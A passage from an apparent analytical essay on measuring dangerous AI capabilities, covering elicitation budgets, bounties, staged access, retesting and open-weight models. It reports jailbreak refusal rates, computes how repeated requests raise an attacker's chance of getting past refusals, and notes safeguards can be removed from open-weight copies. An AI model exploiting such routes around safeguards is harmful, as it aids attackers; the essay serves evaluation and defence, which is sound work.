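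But nobody has found the budget at which the scores stop rising. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on those tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Along with the score, a developer can report how fast it was still rising at the largest budget tried, so that readers can see how much further an attacker with more money might get.

Outside testers help by bringing different harnesses and ideas about what to try. Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, in which a developer or government pays whoever gets the best performance from a model. The best AI team in their own inexpensive contest finished in the top 5% of all teams. They point out that hundreds of hacking contests already take place each year, but most lack support for AI entrants.

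An open contest is hard to arrange for a model that may be too dangerous to release. A developer could hold one for its previous model and use the result as a first estimate of g, or invite a small group to try the new model. Even trusted testers may receive an early version, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. AISI concluded from its second test that big changes in capability do not always require a new release, so a developer should test again after further training.

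### Staged access and retesting

Staged access gives skilled outsiders time with a model before everyone has it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a small group access to Astra's full hacking abilities, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and planned to watch how the model performed there before widening access. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't judge whether the group had the skill or motive to look for the model's limits. A defender busy repairing its own systems may never try the attacks that would reveal an elicitation gap.

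Safeguards can also reduce the number of useful attempts an attacker gets. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests and Sol refused 59% in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. If each request to Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten requests would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds separate filters and monitoring, which can stop an account before it has made many attempts.

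After release, a developer can repeat its tests whenever someone publishes a better harness, and tighten access if the new score crosses a threshold. OpenAI's framework provides for such retesting. This works only while the developer controls the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run their own copy. As AISI points out, users can remove the safeguards from that copy, and the developer can never withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has only one chance to apply the warning rule, before release, and the margin has to cover every later improvement in elicitation, including further training by others.

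Open models also limit how long restrictions on closed ones remain useful. AISI found that the best open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It does not treat this lag as a forecast of when open models will make the same jumps as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Repeated attempts with some open models are also cheap. At list prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $1,200.

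### Abilities that are harder to check

On a hopeful reading of the hacking record, each released model gives thousands of people a reason to look for what its developer missed, so before its next model is ready, the developer can learn how much it usually misses. Some of this knowledge may apply beyond hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. AISI also calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete doubled every 4.2 months, close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months for hacking tasks.

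Software flaws are unusually easy to check, and many people have reasons to look for them. Companies pay for reports, and maintainers publish their fixes. No similar group is publicly trying to get instructions for a biological weapon out of new models, and checking a full set of instructions could require a laboratory. If nobody reports a success, it may only mean that nobody qualified has tried.

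The elicitation gap itself may also be a different size. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from raising the token limit well above what published tests typically use:

| Benchmark | Limit raised from | Limit raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
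| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The programming tests already allowed large budgets, so their small gains are no surprise. HealthBench started with the smallest limit and still gained almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

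The ability to check answers explains part of the pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it wasn't. On HealthBench, the best of several answers was much better than the first, but without feedback, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. An attacker who can't identify the good answer gets little benefit from producing it.

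Even within security, the effect of a larger budget depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that a larger budget raised success on capture-the-flag attack tasks but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive investigation.

Repeated attempts may add less for abilities that are hard to check, which would make a developer's score a better guide to what an attacker can do. But the developer also has far fewer outside discoveries to show how large the margin should be. It has to build that record itself, for example by retesting its older models each time elicitation improves. Until it has that record, it can act before its models reach a threshold, as OpenAI did in June 2025 when it described stronger safeguards and further tests because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.
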